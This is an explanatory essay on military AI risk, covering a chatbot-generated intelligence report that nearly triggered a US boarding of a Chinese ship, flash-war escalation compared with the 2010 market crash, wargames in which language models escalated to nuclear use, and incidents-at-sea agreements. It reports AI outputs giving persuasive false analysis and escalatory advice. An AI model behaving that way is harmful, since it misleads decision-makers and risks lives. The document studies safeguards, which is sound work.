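CNN's sources suggested why an analyst might not check AI output. Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account. Several sources said younger analysts in particular were used to AI tools and more likely to trust them. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, adds that AI models can make false analysis sound persuasive.

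An analyst working without AI could also have misidentified the cargo. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and shadowed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found none. But AI gets people to a bad idea faster, as one of CNN's sources put it. In 2026 one person with a chatbot could combine public records and intercepts that might otherwise have passed through several specialists, any of whom could have questioned the result.

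### Why the final check worked

Officials had time because the target was a ship. A cargo ship traveling at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles a day, and American forces could choose when to board it. Waiting would have risked letting the cargo reach port, whereas a Patriot crew that waited for more information risked being hit by a missile.

Four of the five conditions for a working human check were met at the end. Officials had a chance to intervene before anyone boarded, enough time to use it, and the power to stop the operation. At least one official was also willing to question a report that everyone else was acting on, even with aircraft already in the air.

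Independent evidence is the condition about which least is known. The manifest and the intercepts still existed, so officials could have compared them with the report. CNN's account does not reveal whether they began with that comparison or became suspicious after learning that a chatbot had been involved. In the first case, a requirement to trace each claim to its source might have exposed the error before the aircraft took off, and in the second, a label disclosing the chatbot's involvement might have done so.

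### Whether it was luck

Townhall concludes from the incident that human judgement is indispensable. People caught the error, and software that ordered boardings on its own might not have rechecked the report. But people had also passed the error along, and they caught it only just before the operation. A comment in the Guardian, reported in 24ur's *Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno*, instead blamed the government's dependence on error-prone systems.

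The check came late, and the public cannot tell whether it was routine or lucky. If special operations forces always review the underlying intelligence before a boarding, the system worked as designed and would probably work again. If someone just happened to question the intelligence that day, it might not work next time.

An investigation into another incident in the same war suggests how a check can fail even when somebody has the right information. An American missile hit an Iranian school in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two central failures: people had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the school, and the military's systems did not share information properly.

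The reliability of the last check matters more as more people use these tools. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people had used the Pentagon's main AI platform, GenAI.mil, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. It is unclear whether the analyst used this platform, and much of its use must be routine office work.

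Still, suppose that personnel enter 20 million prompts in five months, that one in 100,000 leads to a false intelligence report, and that one in 100 of those reports sets off a military operation. That would mean about five unjustified operations a year. A final check that caught 95% of them would let one through roughly every four years, and a check that caught 80% would let through about one a year. Either check would probably succeed in a single case, as the one in spring 2026 did.

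Uncaught errors of this kind should at least leave traces. A boarding party that found no nuclear components would know the intelligence had been wrong, and China would probably complain. But the traces can take time to become public. American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean in November 2025, and *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) revealed the raid in the Wall Street Journal a month later.

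That raid also gives some reason to doubt that the 2026 incident "almost started a war". The troops seized and later destroyed cargo bound from China to Iran that had possible military uses. They let the ship go, according to Reuters' *US forcers ‘raided’ vessel heading from China to Iran in Indian Ocean* (2025). No war with China followed. Boarding a Chinese vessel by force during a war would have been a greater provocation, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. But war with China would still have required several further decisions by both governments. The safer conclusion is that the United States almost boarded a Chinese ship on false grounds.

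### Labels, sources and a second analyst

The simplest safeguard is to label intelligence that comes from AI. Labels on whole documents would soon tell readers very little, because analysts use AI for formatting as well as analysis, so almost every document would carry one. Labelling the particular claim would be more useful: "a chatbot identified this cargo from the manifest, and nobody has confirmed it". Even that might not make readers sceptical enough, since the West Point cadets followed an AI's advice about as readily as a human's. The cadets were warier of an adviser described as still in testing, so a label should include how reliable the tool is known to be on that kind of question.

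Source-tracing would link each important claim to the record behind it, so that a commander's staff could open the manifest and read the entry. Someone would still have to check the linked records, because a chatbot can cite a document that does not support its claim or does not exist. Some readers may lack clearance for the intercepts and need someone with clearance to check those on their behalf. If anyone found an error, the same links could be used to send a correction to everyone who had received the report.

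A third safeguard is to have a second analyst, who has not seen the machine's conclusion, judge from the raw intelligence what the ship is carrying. This analyst should not ask the same chatbot. An opinion article summarised in Head Topics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that American agencies will probably rely on the same few models, so several assessments could agree because they share one source. A second analysis takes time and skilled people, so the military might require it only when a report could lead to the use of force against another state. Hours of extra work would have been acceptable in this case, but not in air defence.

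American rules already contain parts of the first two safeguards. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in January 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods and to distinguish the underlying information from their own judgements. Directive 206, from the same month, requires source citations in finished analysis. On a natural reading, an analyst who relied on a chatbot to identify a cargo should have disclosed that as part of the method. But the directives predate modern chatbots, and it isn't publicly known whether they cover the report on the ship.

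Rules specific to AI seem patchier. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Another source told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

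Washington could also have asked Beijing about the cargo before sending a boarding party. In 1993 China agreed to an inspection of the Yinhe, which settled the question without a fight. Beijing still resented the accusation, and the United States refused to apologise. Asking has a drawback when the intelligence is right, since the crew might throw the cargo overboard or change course. Here it would have done very little harm, and it would have given the Americans evidence that no chatbot had processed.

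## Machines reacting to machines: the 2010 market crash and wargames

Officials had time to recheck the report on the Chinese ship because the ship was slow and nobody aboard was shooting. People would have far less time if armed machines on both sides were responding to each other. Writers on military AI call a battle that starts this way a "flash war", after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. In a flash war, each system would do what its designers intended, but together they would fight a battle that neither government had ordered, before anyone could stop it.

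Scholars in China and the United States have described something similar, combat too fast for people to control. CNAS reports that Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

### Two modest rules

Suppose two rival navies patrol the same waters with armed uncrewed boats. Each boat is programmed to return fire after two seconds with 10% more rounds than it last received, which its designers consider firm but proportionate. One boat then fires ten rounds because of a fault.

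| Seconds since the first burst | Replies so far | Rounds in the latest burst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 42 |
| 60 | 30 | 174 |

If an officer ashore needed 60 seconds to notice the shooting, work out what was happening and order a halt, the boats would by then have made 30 replies and fired about 1,800 rounds between them. If each boat took 20 seconds to reply, the officer would step in after three replies, when the latest burst was only 13 rounds.

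The exchange grows if the two boats' response rates multiply to more than 1. If country A's boat fires 1.2 times what it receives and country B's fires 0.9 times, each pair of replies multiplies the firing by 1.08 (1.2 × 0.9), and within a minute it more than triples. B's designers would see the firing die down in every test against a copy of their own boat. They could discover the problem only by testing against A's rule, which A keeps secret.

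Real boats miss, sink and run out of ammunition, so a gun battle would probably not follow this curve for long. The argument is stronger where both sides have to respond at machine speed. An analysis from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation lists cyber defence, electronic warfare, missile defence and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets as needing that speed. According to the analysis, loitering weapons, swarms and software that advises commanders are usually slow enough for people to stay involved, and these slower systems are likely to be the most common on future battlefields.

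### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the joint findings they published in May and September of that year.

Prices had been falling for much of the day. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

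High volume normally means plenty of buyers, so tying the pace of a large sale to volume was fairly sensible. But volume also rises when the same contracts keep changing hands. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for nine minutes and then sold aggressively for three. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The fast traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half. If they raised volume from 10,000 trades a minute to 30,000 (round numbers for illustration), the program would go from selling 900 contracts a minute to 2,700 without one new long-term buyer.

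By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts worth $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Long-term sellers as a group had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and long-term buyers had bought only about 50,000. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell to about 9% below the previous day's close but finished the day only about 3% down.

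At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers appeared and prices stabilised. The fund manager's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The market therefore recovered without anyone identifying that program and switching it off.

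Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. The pause probably helped by interrupting the loop and letting buy orders build up while nobody could sell. Prices might have turned then anyway, and the crash can't be rerun to check. But the timing is suggestive, and slides from the SEC (2010) also date the rebound from the pause. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well, although FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's concern that five seconds might be too short after major news.

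The pause covered only one market. At about the same time, buyers began to disappear from the market for individual shares, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash.

The regulators found no sign of market manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash. Armed forces could face a similar risk of catalytic escalation, because an outsider who understood how two navies' programs responded could feed one of them a false signal.

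### What war lacks

The analogy between markets and war fails in several ways, and most of the differences make escalation in war look harder to stop or reverse. An exchange can halt all trading at once because everyone trades on its computers. When two navies fight, each can stop only its own weapons, and no third party can stop both. An exchange can also cancel trades afterward, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. Falling prices eventually attract bargain hunters, while a growing barrage attracts no one who profits from ending it.

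The regulators could reconstruct the crash to the second from records that every trader accepted. After a clash at sea, each government would have only its own logs and would have reason to doubt the other's. Even with the ship's recorded data, the Vincennes investigation took weeks to correct the first American account.

Some differences between markets and war make runaway escalation less likely in war. Ships and missiles take time to move, and governments can choose not to connect one weapon to another. An exchange of fire also has to grow before it becomes a war. A CNAS commentary (2024) points out that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation, and that leaders often hold back after provocations, as American leaders did during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders could show the same restraint after learning that two boats had been sunk overnight.

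That history is reassuring about the aftermath of a short clash, but less so about a long or very destructive one, because leaders in the past cases still had undamaged forces and time to think. If machines destroyed satellites or warning radars in the first minute of an exchange, leaders might have neither.

### RAND's wargame

Wong and colleagues explored this danger in a wargame for RAND, an American research institute, and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players acted out a future crisis in East Asia that set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had many crewed ships, while the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied more on uncrewed forces.

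In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the wargame, China announced that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI that advised its commanders. The attack did little harm because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the AI. The United States and Japan then set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy for exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim. China only watched these exercises.

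China next followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the Americans and Japanese sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down the uncrewed ones. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

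RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, though, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed. The one-ship blockade confused the Americans because no human admiral would have ordered it, and they would have been just as confused if it had taken a week. And the side that had kept people in charge chose to sink the submarine.

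Uncrewed forces had mixed effects in the wargame. China could sink a cargo ship with nobody aboard without expecting much of a response, so having no crew made the first shots easier to fire but also less likely to provoke retaliation. Similarly, in June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. RAND suggests that crewed forces may deter an attack better, and judges escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire.

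Players also switched their systems to different autonomy settings to show resolve. A commander who hands control to a machine can claim to be unable to back down. But the signal works only if the commander announces the setting and the opponent believes it. If the opponent doesn't, the commander has given up time to intervene without gaining anything.

One game is worth playing because it can reveal a path to war that planners had not considered, but it provides very little evidence of how likely that path is. Even if only 5% of such games escalated, a single game could be one of them, so the result is compatible with almost any rate above that. The two sides also differed in their aims and forces, not just in how much they delegated, so the game can't isolate the effect of delegation. Neither country had fielded such systems on a large scale, so the people running the game had to imagine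 how the systems would behave.

Researchers can fix some of this with repeated games and random assignment. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. That design tests how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's machines, but not what happens when two sets of machines interact.

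### Language models as leaders

Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated leaders in wargames because the models can play hundreds of games overnight. These games are more relevant to the advice a commander might receive, and to what happens when two automated decision-makers keep responding to each other, than to the control of a gun or a missile interceptor, which would use different, faster programs.

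In an early experiment of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model govern eight invented nations. They tested several models, all now obsolete. Most escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear use.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, added a human comparison by putting 107 national security experts through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China as model-simulated players. Later papers describe the result differently. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they can be. Both papers report that changes to the scenario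 strongly affected the models' answers.

Payne, a strategist at King's College London, set three models against each other and against themselves in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

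| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side lowered its level of force only 25% of the time.

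Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Payne had written a rule that gave every nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side that suffered the accident knew that it was one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, but this frequency reflects Payne's rule rather than the real world, since 20 nuclear-level actions with a 10% risk each would produce at least one accident 88% of the time. Still, the two games show that a side that stops just short of a catastrophic step can end up taking it by accident.

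The same model could look peaceful or aggressive depending on its opponent and whether the game had a deadline. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing, while two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. As with the boats, a test against one opponent would be a poor guide to what happens against another.

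### Whether the rules of the game cause the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A player trying to win under this rule should try to act more forcefully than its opponent every turn, much like the programs on the two boats. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One leader's profile describes him as dramatic and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning to a state that the opportunity might not come again.

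Payne replies that all three models had the same rules and prompts, played both roles and still behaved very differently. This shows that the choice of model affects behavior, but not that the models would escalate without a reason to. He also acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, looked for the same behaviour and at first didn't find it. The two analysts, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the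 dispute on its own terms.

They ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in both the goals and the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to separate the effects of these two differences. Repetition alone won't reveal a bias that every copy of a model shares, so they also want to compare the model with human players and other models. Their own players showed one such bias in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

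Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or a score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation. They chose nuclear threats more often, and the combined rate for use and threats ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

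GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study and in fewer than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Some of that difference arises because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single answers. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest presumably comes from the opponent, the scoring and the deadlines. The fixed list of options explains less than one might expect, because when Jensen and colleagues let models reject every option and propose their own, most of the proposals resembled something already on the list.

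So language models don't seem to have a fixed tendency to escalate. This is only modestly reassuring, because the conditions that led to escalation are common in military planning. A staff officer who asks a model for advice will often give it an objective, a deadline and a list of options.

The advice may also change when the same question is repeated. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Repeating the question is therefore an easy way to expose an unstable recommendation, but consistent answers don't show that a recommendation is sound, just as rereading the same sensor can't confirm an attack. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

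### Does the side with a person in the loop lose?

Military planners worry about speed because, in the example of the two boats, a navy that required an officer to approve every burst would fire once while its rival fired 30 times. The argument is that if a rival automates, a country has to automate too or accept defeat, and neither will wait because both can foresee this. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation thinks that faster decisions will give a side an "overwhelming advantage". It also notes that the United States and Japan lost the initiative to China in RAND's game because they kept people in charge.

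That game only weakly supports the argument. China set the pace of the war but did not clearly win it. Its blockade failed, it lost a crewed submarine, and the United States might have attacked its carriers if play had continued.

The argument also considers the harm of being slow but not the harm of an accidental war. The table below uses invented numbers to include both. A country gains 10 from being faster than its rival, loses 10 from being slower, and loses 1,000 in an accidental war. The chance of such a war in a crisis is zero if neither side automates and 0.1% if one does.

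| | Rival keeps a person in the loop | Rival automates; 0.5% risk of war if both do | Rival automates; 2% risk of war if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a person in the loop | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| Automate | 9 | −5 | −20 |

When the risk is 0.5%, each country does better by automating, whether or not its rival does, so both end up at −5 when they could have had 0. This is the trap that the speed argument describes, and an agreement between the two countries could get them out of it. At 2%, a country does better by keeping a person in the loop even after its rival has automated. The tipping point is a risk of 1.1%.

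Nobody can measure that risk, and a government that has tested its own software thoroughly will tend to underestimate it, because the danger comes from how that software interacts with the rival's. But leaders do seem to weigh it. Harvard's Belfer Center expects the United States to avoid fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because senior policymakers will worry about escalation. A blockade develops over days, so they would give up little by waiting for a person to decide, far less than if a missile were seconds from a ship.

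### Pauses, distance and thresholds

A military can slow an exchange without having a person approve every shot. The simplest way is to cap how many rounds a machine may fire in a burst without approval. If A's boat is capped at 20, B's boat never fires back more than 22, because its program only adds 10% to what it receives. After a minute the boats have fired about 600 rounds instead of 1,800, and the bursts are no longer growing. B doesn't have to agree to the cap or even know about it. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution similarly thought safety protocols for uncrewed craft were worth adopting even if China refused.

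A cap does not help against a rival who is attacking on purpose, since that rival will fire whether or not the other side holds back. A navy could therefore cap only what it fires at the other side's forces and leave its defences against incoming missiles uncapped. Even that carries some risk, because crews can fire when they wrongly believe they are defending themselves, as those of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries did.

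An automatic pause would stop the boat's fire after a set number of bursts until a person decided what to do. The pause would have to be much longer than the five seconds in Chicago, because the officer in the example needs 60 seconds, and American officers needed six to eight minutes to dismiss the false warning of November 1979. B could use that time to attack, or could mistake the silence for reloading. A pause is safer if both sides have one and each can recognize the other's.

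Rivals could agree in advance on where uncrewed systems may operate, keeping the machines apart and giving officers more time to react. Two boats approaching each other at 30 knots each close one nautical mile a minute, so each extra mile of separation gives an officer another minute. Distance helps less with aircraft, which cover ten nautical miles a minute at 600 knots, and it gives almost no protection against a cyberattack.

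People can also keep control of the most important decisions and leave other shots to the machine. A commander might let software shoot down drones and incoming missiles but require a person's approval before it fires on a crewed ship, a target on land or anything connected to nuclear forces. Few shots in an ordinary exchange would require approval, so waiting for it would cause little delay.

The software still has to recognise when it is about to cross the line, which is hard if it can't tell a crewed vessel from an uncrewed one. The rival may also draw the line somewhere else. In RAND's game, China may have regarded sinking an empty cargo ship and shooting down a few uncrewed aircraft as minor steps, but together they led the United States and Japan to sink a crewed submarine. A limit on total damage, as well as on each kind of target, would have brought a Chinese officer back into the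 decision before that happened.

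## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its proposed successor for autonomous systems

A navy can limit its own machines' fire unilaterally, but it needs a rival's cooperation to keep the rival's machines at a distance. The main precedent for such cooperation is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

By then, American and Soviet sailors and pilots had been harassing each other for about ten years. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes ships deliberately bumping each other, aircraft flying low over decks, and mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had made several close passes by an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. In another incident, Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer that was keeping them away from a carrier.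 Washington had proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970.

### What the two navies promised

The agreement applies to warships, their support vessels and military aircraft on and over the high seas. Its main obligations for captains and pilots are in four articles:

- Article II binds commanders to the international collision regulations (COLREGs), which settle who gives way when ships meet and what lights and signals they show.
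- Article III requires ships to stay "well clear" of each other and not to obstruct the other navy's formations. A ship that is shadowing another must not endanger or embarrass it. Ships must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and they must signal when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Article IV requires pilots to approach the other side's ships and aircraft cautiously. It forbids mock attacks, aerobatics over ships, and dropping anything hazardous near them.
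- Article VI requires advance notice of actions that would endanger ships or aircraft.

In *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, Raynova (2016) lists aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side as simulated attacks. A crew that sees a launcher swing towards it can't tell a drill from an imminent shot, so the ban on such simulations removes one of the most likely causes of a mistaken first strike.

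According to the Federation of American Scientists, the notice is normally three to five days. Naval attachés in the two capitals exchange information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The first of these contacts led to a 1973 protocol that also banned mock attacks on nonmilitary ships.

The agreement gives no figure for "well clear". Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed distance and the Americans did not, so the two sides left the question to a committee, which never settled it. A captain therefore has to judge a safe distance based on the speed of both ships, the weather and how the other ship is behaving. Anyone who programs an uncrewed vessel to comply has to turn that judgement into numbers.

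### Whether it worked

Pedrozo, citing another author, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. During the Yom Kippur War in autumn 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships supporting opposite sides gathered in the eastern Mediterranean and had no serious incidents. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s".

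This evidence is encouraging but thin. The figures of 100 and 40 come without a definition of an incident, and relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972, which might have led captains to behave better even without an agreement. Lehman's remark partly addresses the second problem, because by 1985 relations had been bad for years and he was a hard-liner with little reason to flatter Moscow. He was, however, praising an agreement that his own department ran. The agreement probably reduced incidents, but nobody can say by how much.

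The 1972 agreement did not end incidents at sea. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American warships in Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The Americans claimed a right of innocent passage there, which the Soviet government denied. The agreement's rules were for the high seas and could not settle that dispute. The two governments published a joint interpretation of the law on passage the following year.

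The agreement lasted partly because both navies were losing aircraft and risking ships through harassment that gained them little. It also didn't require either navy to give up ships or weapons, so there were no forces to count and few ways to cheat. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, adds that naval staffs negotiated the text in just two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention.

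The annual review gave officers a place to raise complaints. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes how this worked in 1980, after an incident involving the American landing ship Harlan County. A Pentagon lawyer warned that Moscow might treat the response some officials wanted as a breach of the whole agreement. The lawyer argued that the United States should instead use the annual review, which existed to seek redress for violations. Two weeks later an American delegation discussed the incident in Moscow, though it declined the more extravagant social events because relations had soured.

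The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and Russian officers met in Washington in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), and in Moscow in May 2021, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021). At both meetings they discussed the past year's aircraft intercepts and encounters between ships.

### Agreements of 1989 and 2014

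In June 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which covers land as well as sea and air. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime* examines it alongside the 1972 agreement for lessons about American and Russian forces today. The two sides agreed to avoid straying into each other's territory, using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, and interfering harmfully with each other's command networks. They could also designate "special caution areas" where their forces would take extra care. Dazzling sensors and jamming control links are now two obvious ways to provoke a response from an uncrewed vehicle, though the agreement's drafters weren't thinking of robots.

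In 2014, 21 Pacific countries, including China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). According to Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts*, the code gives crews a list of English phrases and coloured flares, and advises commanders not to aim guns, missiles or fire-control radar at other ships. It is not legally binding, and China had objected to earlier drafts because they implied legal force. Also in 2014, the United States and China signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and sea encounters that relies on the code, and in 2015 they added a supplement on aircraft.

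### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it. One hit its propeller, and the American operators had to bring it down in the water.

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer who studies uncrewed systems at CNAS, points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the same flying would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. The gap exists because the agreement defines aircraft as "manned" military craft, which excluded almost nothing in 1972.

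A broader definition would probably not have prevented the Reaper collision. The Russian pilots knew what they were flying at, and CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a longer report by Shugart, concedes that confidence-building measures likely would not have stopped it, because a state that wants to break an agreement can. But with a broader definition, Washington could have raised a specific violation with the attachés and at the next annual review, as it did with the Harlan County.

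The Reaper's camera also recorded evidence of the encounter. Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone, but within two days the Pentagon published video showing a fighter closing in and the damaged propeller afterwards. After the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, the United States took almost seven weeks to publish accurate findings. Publishing a credible record quickly helps somewhat to keep an incident from growing, though it also shows the public exactly what the rival did.

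### Does losing a machine calm a crisis?

The Black Sea collision led to protests and phone calls between defence ministers and military chiefs, and American drones kept flying. Iran's destruction of an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2019 came much closer to causing a war. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because of the deaths it would cause, and the United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

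The absence of a crew probably helped to save lives on both occasions, but it may also have encouraged the attacks. An Iranian commander claimed in 2019 that his forces had chosen not to hit an American patrol aircraft, with about 35 people aboard, that was flying near the drone. If that is true, Iran fired at the drone partly because it had no crew, and the United States held back partly for the same reason.

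RAND's wargame showed the same trade-off, which Shugart describes as a paradox because there is more "bloodless violence" but de-escalation is easier. In a crisis, an attack on a drone could be an extra rung on the escalation ladder, a way to show anger without killing anybody.

Which effect is larger depends on how many more incidents the machines attract. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses two crewed aircraft to a rival in ten years, and that each loss has a 10% chance of leading to a retaliatory strike. The expected number of strikes is 0.2. If the country flies drones instead, the chance per loss might drop to 2%, but the rival might shoot down 15, raising the expected number of strikes to 0.3. With these figures, drones are safer only if losses rise less than fivefold.

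The attacker also has to be able to tell that the drone is uncrewed, and no crewed ship can be nearby. A pilot who wants to send a message without killing anyone may misjudge the distance and hit a crewed ship that the drone was escorting. The 2% also depends on leaders having time to ask, as Trump did, how many people a retaliatory strike would kill. An uncrewed vessel that fires back by itself does so without anyone asking that question.

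### The proposed agreement

In their 2021 CNAS study, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for uncrewed vehicles, mainly in the air and at sea. Governments would have to write it down so that everyone expected the same behaviour, but it would not have to be a treaty. Horowitz and Scharre draw on both the 1972 agreement and maritime prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century onwards. Warships and privateers spent months out of contact with their governments, a position similar to that of an uncrewed vessel with no radio link. States therefore agreed on which ships they could attack, how ships had to identify themselves and what happened to captured crews.

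Prize law also shows how such rules can fail. In the First World War, a submarine that surfaced to search a merchant ship, as the rules required, risked being sunk. The incentive to ignore the rules was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that the best rules are those a state would hurt itself by breaking, such as the duty to accept surrender, since enemies who can't surrender fight to the end.

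Lauren Kahn, who later led the West Point experiment on identifying aircraft, took up the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). She argues that governments should act while military AI is mature enough to matter but still easy to shape. She puts more weight on what happens after an accident, and wants a framework that gives both sides a way out of a fight neither wanted. Shugart's reports contain the most detailed measures, written with the United States and China in mind. The table shows the main proposals alongside the 1972 rules they would inherit.

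| Measure | What the machine must do | What a rival can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Right of way | Follow the collision regulations and turn early enough for others to notice | Its course and speed |
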